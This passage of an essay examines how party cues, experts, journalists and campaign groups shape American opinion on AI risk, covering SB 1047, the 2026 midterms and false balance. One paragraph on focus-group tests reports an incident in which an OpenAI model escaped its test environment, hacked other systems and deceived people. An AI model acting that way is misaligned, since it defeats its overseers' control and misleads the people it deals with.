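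People may still be receptive to an argument even when they know their party's leader disagrees with it. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand report a much larger test, run in September 2021. More than 5,000 Donald Trump and Joe Biden voters who belonged to their candidate's party each gave their opinion on five of 24 policy issues. Before answering, they saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. On the torture of terrorism suspects, for example, some Republicans read about a 2014 Senate report which concluded that techniques such as waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of them also learned that Trump had endorsed such techniques.

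People moved towards their party leader's position when they learned it, often by more than an opposing argument moved them away. But the argument had about the same effect whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* explains that people treated the two as separate pieces of evidence. For instance, if the leader's position raises support by 6 points and the argument lowers it by 4, a person who hears both ends up about 2 points higher, whereas she would end up 6 points higher if loyalty made her ignore the argument. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis with additional checks and confirmed the results.

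This is strong evidence against the idea that a party cue stops people from reasoning. It doesn't show that arguments usually outweigh cues, since a voter can weigh an argument fairly and still agree with her leader. The leaders' positions also came without the supporting arguments that a partisan news channel would normally supply. Most of the issues, such as the death penalty and the estate tax, were old enough for people to have opinions already.

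A leader may have more power over a newer issue. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, played people speeches about immigration by Presidents Obama and Trump, and compared them with an actor's recordings of the same words. The presidents changed beliefs more than the actor did only when they gave members of their own party an unexpected message. Cohen's students likewise rated a plan more favourably when the party they would have expected to oppose it supported it instead. Calvert's model suggests this is sensible, because a surprising recommendation is more informative than a predictable one. But the same effect means that a president who suddenly changed his mind about AI could change many of his supporters' minds too, whether or not he had learned anything new.

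### When party leaders contradict experts

A party cue is most clearly harmful when it leads people away from something experts largely agree on. In *Elite Cues and Citizen Disagreement with Expert Opinion*, David Darmofal (2005) studied policy questions on which the public and experts often differed, and found that people were more likely to reject expert opinion when politicians they favoured had challenged it. People who disagree with experts may therefore be following someone they trust rather than lacking information.

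Darmofal used opinion surveys, which can't fully separate the effect of a politician's words from people's reasons for liking that politician. Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic avoid this problem. *Endorsements vs. information*, a study conducted with health authorities, found that endorsements from partisan figures often reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated, even though those figures agreed with doctors. An endorsement from Trump made some people more willing and others less. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often increased willingness and rarely divided people.

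Weaker evidence suggests that the right messenger can help. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) describes a $100,000 YouTube advertising campaign that showed people a 27-second compilation of Trump's comments about the vaccine on Fox News. The campaign led to an estimated 103 extra vaccinations in the average county that received the advertisements, or about 104,000 in total, at a cost of less than a dollar each. But if the advertisements had done nothing, a result at least this favourable would still have turned up about one time in ten.

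Expert opinion can also persuade people whose party is sceptical of it. *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,054 Americans. Conservatives trusted experts less overall than liberals did, but they still rated a claim that humans are changing the climate as more accurate when it was attributed to an environmental or agricultural scientist than when it had no named source.

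Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk, so a politician can cite those who agree with him rather than contradict expert opinion. One who wants strict rules can quote Geoffrey Hinton, one who wants none can quote Yann LeCun, and both would be accurately reporting what a distinguished scientist thinks. A voter who checks her party's position by looking for an expert who supports it will always find one, so she learns almost nothing from the check.

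### Where the parties stand on AI

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans were uneasy about AI but didn't think either party had the answer. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults. Sixty-four percent, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast in the United States. Eight percent said it was developing too slowly.

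When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent of respondents chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 31 percent approved, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Trump has been fairly clear that he opposes slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. Yet a majority of Republicans say development is too fast. Some may not have heard his view, and others may disagree with it. Some may also agree with him while disliking the pace, because they think letting China get ahead would be worse.

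Other Republicans' position is less clear than Trump's. The party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Trump repealed it in January 2025, and that December he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. But in July 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. Republican supporters may pay more attention to the president than to the senators. In one national survey experiment, they followed their leader about as closely when other Republican politicians disagreed with him as when nobody did. Dissent among Democratic politicians reduced but did not eliminate their leader's influence.

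Democratic politicians generally call for more regulation than Trump does, but in 2026 they had no president to speak for them, and some of the most prominent have opposed particular safety laws. The two parties' supporters want many of the same things. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both said keeping AI under human control and protecting workers should be high priorities. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment. A June poll in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found partisan gaps of only one to six points on the main safety measures it tested.

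### AI in the 2026 midterms

The midterm campaigns did little to clarify the parties' positions. According to Fortune, data centres were prominent in major races. They are a real local issue because they use land, water and a lot of electricity. But a candidate who opposes one near her district may have no view on whether AI could escape human control, so her stance on data centres is a poor guide to how she would vote on a safety bill.

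Much of the money came from political action committees, which raise funds to help or defeat candidates. The two main networks both worked across party lines. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, favoured light national rules over separate state laws. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026.

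Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York state assembly who was running for Congress, had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Yet some of the network's advertisements against him were about his earlier job at the software company Palantir and its work for immigration authorities. A Democrat who turned against Bores because of those advertisements would have responded to a cue about immigration from funders who cared about AI.

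Californians in 1988 could learn what the insurance industry wanted from how it spent its money. A voter in 2026 could use political spending in a similar way if she knew which network supported a candidate and what that network wanted. Knowing only that the AI industry supported him wasn't enough, because one leading company was funding the other side. She couldn't rely on party labels instead, because each network supported both Democrats and Republicans.

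### California's SB 1047

Experts, companies and Democratic politicians had already split among themselves over a California bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

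| | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng |
| Democrats | Scott Wiener, most Democratic state legislators | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna, Governor Gavin Newsom |
| Companies and executives | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |

A Democrat in San Francisco who had no time to read the bill would have found prominent members of her party on both sides. Her state senator had written it, while Pelosi, who represented the city in Congress, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Winners of the Turing Award were also on both sides. Cohen's students learned that 95 percent of their party in the House agreed. She had no such signal, so her opinion could have depended on whichever name she happened to hear.

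She could have done a little better by asking who had acted against their own interests. Musk owned an AI company that the bill was likely to cover, so his support was more surprising than OpenAI's opposition. But he might have wanted to burden his rivals, and he had warned about AI for years. Anthropic's support was also informative, but lukewarm. After Wiener weakened the bill, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain.

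Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, so it could miss small models used for dangerous purposes and give the public a false sense of security. Supporters replied that only the largest models were likely to have the most dangerous abilities, and that the cost threshold would spare small companies. This was partly a disagreement about how to write a good law, so someone very worried about AI could have agreed with Newsom, and someone who thought catastrophe unlikely could still have wanted the safety plans.

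A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A voter who had concluded from the veto that Newsom opposed AI safety laws would have been wrong. A politician's position on one bill is therefore weak evidence of their position on the next, at least until the party has settled on a general approach.

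### Climate change and the cost of clear cues

American parties were once closer on climate change. In 2008, both main presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a limit on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. Within a few years, most leading Republicans opposed such a limit.

Conservatives who followed politics learned their side's new position on global warming. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives doubted warming largely because of what politicians and commentators said about it, and that those who followed the news closely were the most sceptical. In the 1990s, before the news presented warming as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives had been more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about it. Doubts about evolution were unrelated to how much political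 news people followed, which suggests that conservatives weren't rejecting science in general.

Party cues can also influence people who support the other party. *Party Cues in the News* (2020) tracked news coverage and climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and found that scepticism moved with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, even among Republican supporters. Republicans may have taken Democratic enthusiasm as a reason for doubt. These trends could have had a common cause, but a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans also supported the idea that people react against the other party. If opinion about AI follows this pattern, a Democratic campaign about the danger of extinction could make Republicans less worried, even if no Republican leader replied.

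Education doesn't protect people from the influence of party cues. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* explains that when party leaders openly disagree, college-educated Democrats and Republicans tend to be further apart than less educated ones, because they are better at noticing where their side stands. If the parties took opposite positions on AI, the best-informed voters might therefore divide first.

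### Would clearer cues inform voters or only sort them?

Party cues inform voters when they bring voters' choices closer to the ones they would make with full information. Cues merely sort voters if they make each party's supporters agree more with one another, and less with the other side, without bringing their choices closer to informed ones. Both effects can produce the same poll results.

Suppose 60 percent of each party's supporters favour a law requiring safety tests. Democratic leaders then endorse the law, Republican leaders reject it, and support moves to 80 percent among Democrats and 40 percent among Republicans. The cues have helped if fully informed supporters would have reached those same levels because the two parties weigh safety and growth differently. But if 70 percent of informed Democrats and 60 percent of informed Republicans would have favoured the law, the cues have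 done harm. In that case, Democrats have gone from 10 points below their informed level of support to 10 points above it, and Republicans have gone from matching theirs to being 20 points below it.

Clear cues are useful because voters can't reward or punish a party that takes no position. Someone who wants mandatory safety tests can't vote for them if neither candidate mentions the subject. Cues probably also help when supporters of the two parties want different things, as they seem to on competition with China. A Republican who highly values economic growth learns something relevant to her choice when she hears that a Democratic bill would reduce it.

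Supporters of both parties already want much the same thing on the danger of losing control of AI. They would mostly rely on their leaders to judge how likely loss of control is and which rules would prevent it, but politicians have no special knowledge of either. If the parties took opposite positions on this, they would probably divide voters along party lines more than inform them. On climate change, people could check a party cue against the scientific consensus and see that it had misled the party's followers. There is no such consensus on AI, so each party could go on believing that the other side's voters had been misled.

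Agreement between politicians who usually disagree would be a better cue. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a liberal Democratic one, introduced a bill requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to a federal testing programme before release. Neither was simply following his party, and a voter whose politics lie between theirs has more reason to trust their joint recommendation than one from either party alone, though both senators could be wrong about the danger.

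## Scientists, journalists and campaign groups as intermediaries

Most of what voters hear about expert opinion on AI reaches them through at least one intermediary, and often through several. A scientist describes her field to a reporter, a campaign group quotes the article, and a politician repeats the quotation. Detail drops out at each step. For example, a headline that gave only the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 10 percent estimate would be easy to remember but would leave out that the estimate assumed rapid progress.

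### Scientists

A scientist who speaks in public knows the evidence, her colleagues' arguments and has some idea of how many of them agree with her, but she usually passes on only her conclusion. Listeners then have to decide how far to trust her. Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) surveyed national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults, who rated their agreement with 13 statements about scientists from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, correction of mistakes, and benefit to the public. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores are more favourable for every statement.

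| Average score | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating of AI scientists to prudence, specifically the belief that their work has unintended consequences. AI scientists scored lowest on this item in both 2024 and 2025. But the gap between them and scientists in general was slightly larger for trustworthiness (0.59 points) than for unintended consequences (0.52), and much smaller for competence (0.26). People seem fairly confident that AI scientists know their subject, but less confident that they are careful or on the public's side. When AI scientists forecast catastrophe,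 it would make more sense to doubt their knowledge than their motives.

It is also unclear whom respondents had in mind when they rated "AI scientists", a term that includes both the engineers who build the technology and the researchers who warn about it. Someone who thinks AI scientists are causing unintended harm partly agrees with Geoffrey Hinton, so her low rating of the profession might make her more willing to believe his warning. It would probably make her less willing to believe a company researcher who says there is nothing to fear. The survey can't show whether this happens, because respondents rated all AI scientists together.

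Views of AI scientists depended much less on politics than views of climate scientists or of scientists in general. On the overall five-point score, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31 percent of the variation in views of climate scientists, but only 2 percent for AI scientists in 2025. A scientist who warns about AI can therefore still get both liberals and conservatives to listen, which is harder for a climate scientist.

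This may not last. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead author Dror Walter says AI has not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". Fifty years ago, Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did, but they now trust them substantially less, according to Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*. Average trust stayed high throughout, so the average alone would not have shown this reversal.

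More recent surveys suggest that Americans of both parties are about equally worried about AI but differ more over what to do. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Those surveyed also differed by party in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. By the summer of 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

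### Whom the public wants to hear from

When pollsters ask Americans whom they trust on AI, scientists without ties to industry usually come first. In May 2026, Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults for the Washington AI Network, a forum for government, industry and others. Fifty-four percent had at least some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, compared with 47 percent for the general public, 41 percent for state governments and 36 percent for Congress. Only 13 percent trusted the heads of AI companies "a lot", and 34 percent didn't trust them at all. The figures are from the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

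The question named no particular scientists, which probably helped scientists as a group, because most people can picture an independent scientist they would like. The question was also about making decisions, and a voter might trust a scientist's account of the danger without wanting that scientist to write the law.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Respondents most often trusted university researchers for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. People who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact were among the most likely to trust none of the sources listed, at 30 percent compared with 20 percent of all respondents. Respondents who knew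 least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

A source's independence can also be hard to judge. *How Journalists Deal with Scientific Uncertainty* (Dunwoody, Hendriks and colleagues, 2018) describes a yellow fever epidemic in Brazil, when the government ran short of vaccine and began giving people a fifth of the normal dose. The Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, the country's best-known research institution, manufactured the vaccine, promoted it and studied how well it worked. In the middle of the campaign, a researcher linked to the foundation argued, in a journal also linked to it, that even a full dose might not protect people for life.

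Employees of leading AI companies build the systems, test them for dangers and explain the results to the public. Bad news from these insiders is strong evidence, but the public may not see it that way. For example, people who hear a trusted institution recommend a vaccine and question it in the same month may conclude that nobody knows what they're doing.

Scientists can limit how much information is lost by saying how sure they are and how many colleagues disagree. Dunwoody and colleagues cite evidence that people find scientists more trustworthy when they admit uncertainty. A scientist might say, "I think the risk is about 10 percent, but many people in my field would say it's below 1 percent." That takes no longer to say than a warning, though a reporter may still leave out the part about other scientists' views.

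### What journalists leave out

Journalists often have good commercial reasons to leave out doubts. Dunwoody and colleagues summarise a study of about 25 cases of German reporting on neuroscience. Some reporters didn't know enough science to realise that a claim was uncertain. Some freelancers expected editors to reject a story that admitted doubt. Others dropped the uncertain claim, added a reservation or quoted a critic. Doubt usually made a story less newsworthy, unless the story was about the doubt.

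Americans put the most trust in outlets that probably have the least specialist knowledge of AI. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* describes a November 2025 survey in which 51 percent trusted information from local television and 47 percent trusted local newspapers. Few local newsrooms can afford a reporter who covers only AI. A general reporter with an afternoon to write about a resignation at an AI company can't easily find out how many researchers share the employee's fears, but can easily call someone who disagrees with them.

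### False balance

Quoting one expert on each side is a sensible default when a reporter doesn't know who is right. It becomes false balance when the two sides get equal space even though far more experts hold one view. A possible remedy is to quote both sides and also tell readers how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this works.

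Koehler used a real panel of leading American economists who regularly say whether they agree with policy statements. He showed each participant one of four statements and the percentage of the panel that agreed, disagreed or was uncertain. Some participants also saw short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, clearly labelled as examples. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages.

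| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed | Chance that two random panel members share a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers overall | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

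Participants had enough information to see that economists largely agreed on the first two statements and not on the last two. Among the 393 people in the analysis, those who also read the comments distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of issue. The comments made little difference to how people judged the divided statements, but people who had read them saw less consensus on the statements with strong agreement and were less likely to think there was enough agreement on those to guide government policy.

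Of Koehler's three measures of perceived agreement, the comments had the clearest effect on people's ratings of how much agreement there was on a seven-point scale. The effect was not statistically significant when people predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. Readers may therefore remember roughly what the numbers were and still feel that the experts disagree. The order of the comments also affected answers to one question. People rated the case for using expert opinion as a guide to policy at 3.25 out of 5 when the supportive comment came first, and at 2.87 when the opposing comment did.

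Three similar experiments used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read extracts from the best and worst reviews. In the version that required them to rate each extract, those who read extracts gave the good films an average of 84.0, while those who saw only the counts gave them 88.9. Scores for the mediocre films were almost the same. The effect was smaller when people could skim the extracts, which suggests that a lively quotation in a real article might do more harm than these experiments found.

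Koehler didn't establish why this happens. One possibility is that people forget how someone came to be quoted. In an older experiment he describes, people watched an interview with a cruel prison guard, and even those who knew he was unusual formed a worse opinion of prison guards in general. Another possibility is that seeing two sides makes people think of the question as an even split. Koehler's participants were all paid Americans recruited online, who read about subjects few of them felt strongly about, so the results may not carry over to people who already have firm views about AI.

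### What false balance would hide about AI

Experts are divided on the chance of an AI catastrophe, which makes it more like the minimum wage question than the carbon tax question. A debate between Hinton and Yann LeCun probably gives viewers a roughly accurate impression of that division, even if it doesn't show how many researchers are on each side. Koehler's evidence suggests that such debates are more likely to mislead viewers on points where experts mostly agree. As described earlier, prominent sceptics and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* both accept that nobody has solved alignment and that companies should be more open. A programme that books the same two opponents for every AI story could make even these points look disputed.

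Critics accuse the media of false balance in both directions. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) complains that a documentary about AI opened with the most frightening predictions and "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it". A December 2024 article from Nieman Lab compares coverage of AI risk with the decades in which reporters treated climate change as an open debate. The two complaints assume different things about what experts believe, but researchers are divided on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The climate comparison would be fair if they agreed that it is, and Techdirt's complaint would be stronger if nearly all of them dismissed the idea.

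### Weight-of-evidence reporting

In weight-of-evidence reporting, a journalist describes both views but also finds out and tells the audience where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. Koehler notes that the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR have adopted such guidelines. His own results suggest that this helps less than its supporters hope, because quoting both sides can obscure the balance of expert opinion even when the audience is given an exact count.

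In a panel discussion with colleagues, the communication researcher Sharon Dunwoody responded to Koehler's findings by suggesting that journalists leave out the quotations. She recommended that they instead state plainly how many relevant scientists support a claim, and put further explanation on the website for the few readers who want it. She and a colleague tested such a statement in a story about a non-political scientific disagreement. They found that it helped readers judge the state of expert opinion more accurately, and that readers then used it to decide what was probably true.

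A reporter who wants to summarize expert opinion on AI risk must first decide whose opinions to count. Machine learning researchers, safety specialists and forecasters give quite different answers, and no professional body has the authority to choose between them. The choice hardly matters for climate change, because any reasonable list of climate scientists gives nearly the same result, but a reporter covering AI could pick the list that supports her story and still describe its members' opinions accurately.

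A reporter has to give a range of probabilities instead of a count of people for and against. Using the 2023 AI Impacts survey, she could write, "Half of the AI researchers who replied put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent or less, but more than a third put it at 10 percent or more." This tells readers whose estimates these are and how much they vary, without relying on two famous people arguing. A careful reporter would also mention the low response rate.

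Counting experts also makes early warnings easier to dismiss. If only a few people have noticed a real danger, an accurate count will make them look like cranks until others notice it too. Weight-of-evidence reporting describes current expert opinion, so journalists still need to investigate unpopular but checkable claims.

### What the coverage contains

News about AI risk is mostly about dangers other than extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 12,385 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model sorted the harms they mentioned into seven categories. Of the American articles, 37 percent mentioned social, economic or environmental harms, 31 percent mentioned malicious use, and 20 percent mentioned failures of safety or the limits of AI systems. This last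 category includes ordinary chatbot mistakes as well as loss of control, so the share mentioning extinction must have been smaller.

Left-leaning American outlets' examples of these safety problems were about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards users can easily break, while right-leaning outlets' examples were more often about AI wiping out humanity or escaping human control. A conservative reader might therefore have seen more about extinction than a liberal one. But Allaham and colleagues give examples, not counts, and outlets they classed as right-wing supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. They also couldn't collect most paywalled articles, so the sample is weak evidence of what readers of subscription newspapers saw.

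The people a journalist quotes may affect the tone of the story. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year to June 2022. The coverage was generally cautious, but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone, since a reporter writing a positive piece about a new product may not look for anyone else. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes that industry sources tend to lead the coverage.

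*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, summarises a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. The study found that reporters often treated AI's arrival as unavoidable but its effects as uncertain, which suggests that the press does more than repeat hype. Readers who come to think of AI as unavoidable may see little point in asking whether companies should build advanced AI at all.

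Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47 percent of 498 Danish articles about AI in companies as positive. Based on 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) describes a shift from AI as a "productivity tool" to AI as "strategic infrastructure". For the dispute about catastrophe, it would be more useful to know how often stories quote a researcher who disagrees and how often they mention any survey of the field. A newspaper could count both in its own archive.

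### Campaign groups with known aims

A campaign group draws on the same expert opinions as a journalist, but openly chooses those that help its cause. Its supporters get a clear recommendation but hear little of the evidence against it. The selection needn't mislead a voter who knows what the group wants, just as Californians could use the insurers' position as a guide in 1988. If a group that opposes nearly all AI regulation fights a bill, she learns that the bill would probably restrict companies. If the same group supports a bill called the AI Safety Act, she has reason to suspect that the bill is weak or would block stricter state laws. She can then vote according to her own opinion of regulation.

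Groups that warn about AI can be informative in the same way, but their aims vary more than outsiders may realise. One may want safety tests, while another wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The second might oppose a testing law because it thinks the law would make dangerous research look respectable. A voter who knows only that "an AI safety group" opposes the law could wrongly conclude that the law loosens safety requirements.

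Trust in the group also matters. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in 2023 survey data that Americans who trusted the government were more likely to support AI regulation, and those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. A company's advertisement against a bill may therefore mostly reassure people who already opposed it. This gives companies a motive to pay for the same advertisement under another name, especially since the AI industry is among the least trusted industries that Morning Consult tracks (*AI Trust Report 2026*, 2026).

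### Hidden and disputed funding

Hidden funding makes honest groups less useful as well as dishonest ones. Imagine an independent consumer group that opposes 70 percent of bad bills and 20 percent of good ones. Its opposition has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 in favour of the bill being bad. An industry group opposes 95 percent of bad bills and 85 percent of good ones, so its opposition has a ratio of only about 1.1. A voter hears that a group with a pleasant name opposes a bill, and thinks there is an even chance that industry secretly pays for it. The ratio is then:

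(0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 95%) / (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 85%) ≈ 1.6

If she started with even odds, she should now be 61 percent sure that the bill is bad. She should have been 78 percent sure if she had known that the group was independent, and 53 percent sure if she had known that industry was paying for it. Secrecy therefore makes the industry group more credible, and the independent group less credible, than they would be if their funding were known.

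In the debate about AI risk, each side accuses the other of serving a hidden interest. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns about the harms of automated systems, compares AI companies with cigarette companies. In 1953, cigarette company executives met in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead protect themselves by flooding public debate with possible future dangers. If he is right, groups that warn about extinction may be helping the companies they criticise.

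Companies may well benefit from such warnings, but that doesn't show that they fund the warnings or that the warnings are false. As described earlier, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction distract people from present harms. The argument is stronger where the funding is known. For example, because Anthropic has funded Public First, voters can't treat that network as independent of the industry, even though it supports stronger safeguards.

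Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that journalists should tell readers about two communities that shape the debate about AI risk. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. The other is the rationality community, a largely online network interested in better reasoning. This would help readers, because warnings from one close community are unlikely to be independent of each other. But being a member isn't the same as being paid, and a newspaper that mentions these ties should also mention ties to AI companies.

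Funding can also connect campaigns to the press. Supporters of work on AI risk have debated how much room the journalism they fund should leave for sceptics. In an online discussion of *the case for journalism on ai*, one participant warned that accurate journalism can't shut out the sceptical view, and the author replied that this was "really fair pushback". Readers of such journalism would still want to know who paid for it, as they would if an AI company had.

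### Message tests

Campaigns test which messages change people's minds and sometimes publish the results. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for groups that want stronger action on AI risk. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to create demand for measures against AI risks more broadly.

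They explain the poor result for extinction partly by human psychology. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. All of this may be true, but some people may just have found the argument unconvincing, and a message test can't distinguish a defensive reaction from a reasonable doubt.

Trippenbach and colleagues also advise campaigners to use the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They recommend vivid stories of present-day harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". Even when such a story is true and the harm terrible, a parent who relies on it to judge how often such harm happens will probably overestimate the frequency, so the method works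 partly by leading people away from an informed view.

It also hides the campaign's reasons. A voter who hears a group talk about children's mental health can't tell whether its founders are mainly worried about extinction. Leading the Future did something similar when it attacked Alex Bores over immigration. In both cases, a voter who agreed with the message might be helping a cause she had never considered. Trippenbach and colleagues at least explain their strategy in public, though few people who see the resulting advertisements will read their paper.

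Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on tests in July in which groups of conservatives and liberals turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. They heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

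For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. The account was much more persuasive with both conservatives and liberals. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Perhaps people find an event they can picture more convincing than an authority whose motives they doubt. That is reasonable up to a point, because the incident is real evidence about how AI systems behave.

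Engagious held small focus groups, published no scores for these comparisons and changed other parts of the script between rounds. It also tested an optimistic script opposing regulation and reported that participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. An opponent of regulation might have written a better script. Engagious didn't name who paid for the research, so readers can't tell whether the client had a reason to want the optimistic script to fail.

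The Washington AI Network's poll included a similar exercise on AI data centres. At first, 47 percent of respondents opposed having them in their community and 34 percent supported it. The pollsters then described benefits including cheaper electricity, subsidised internet, 500 local jobs and money for schools. Opposition fell to 24 percent and support rose to 50 percent. The network, whose 2026 gala sponsors included Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, described community concerns as "movable". But respondents were reacting to a generous offer that a real developer might never make. The Annenberg survey, which described no such offer, found 61 percent opposed to new data centres in their area and 14 percent in favour.

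The Future of Life Institute's poll also gave respondents information that could influence their answers. Before asking about superhuman AI, the poll told them that "many AI researchers" thought human-level systems could lead to superhuman ones within months or even weeks. It mentioned a controversy over whether to build superhuman systems, but didn't say how many researchers doubted the timing. Nearly two-thirds of respondents then supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. Other polls suggest that many of them might have supported a pause anyway, but this result doesn't show what people would think after hearing a fair summary of expert opinion.

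In its first round, Engagious described six policies, and participants supported all of them whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. This result is encouraging for anyone who doubts that the public can settle the argument about extinction, because a campaign could have presented the policies honestly to both groups without first trying to frighten the people who weren't worried.

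## Whether the public's views on AI risk match informed views

Americans give more alarming answers about human extinction than most AI researchers do, but they expect fewer ordinary AI disasters than forecasters do. To judge whether Americans are wrong on either point, we need to estimate what they would think if they knew what specialists know.

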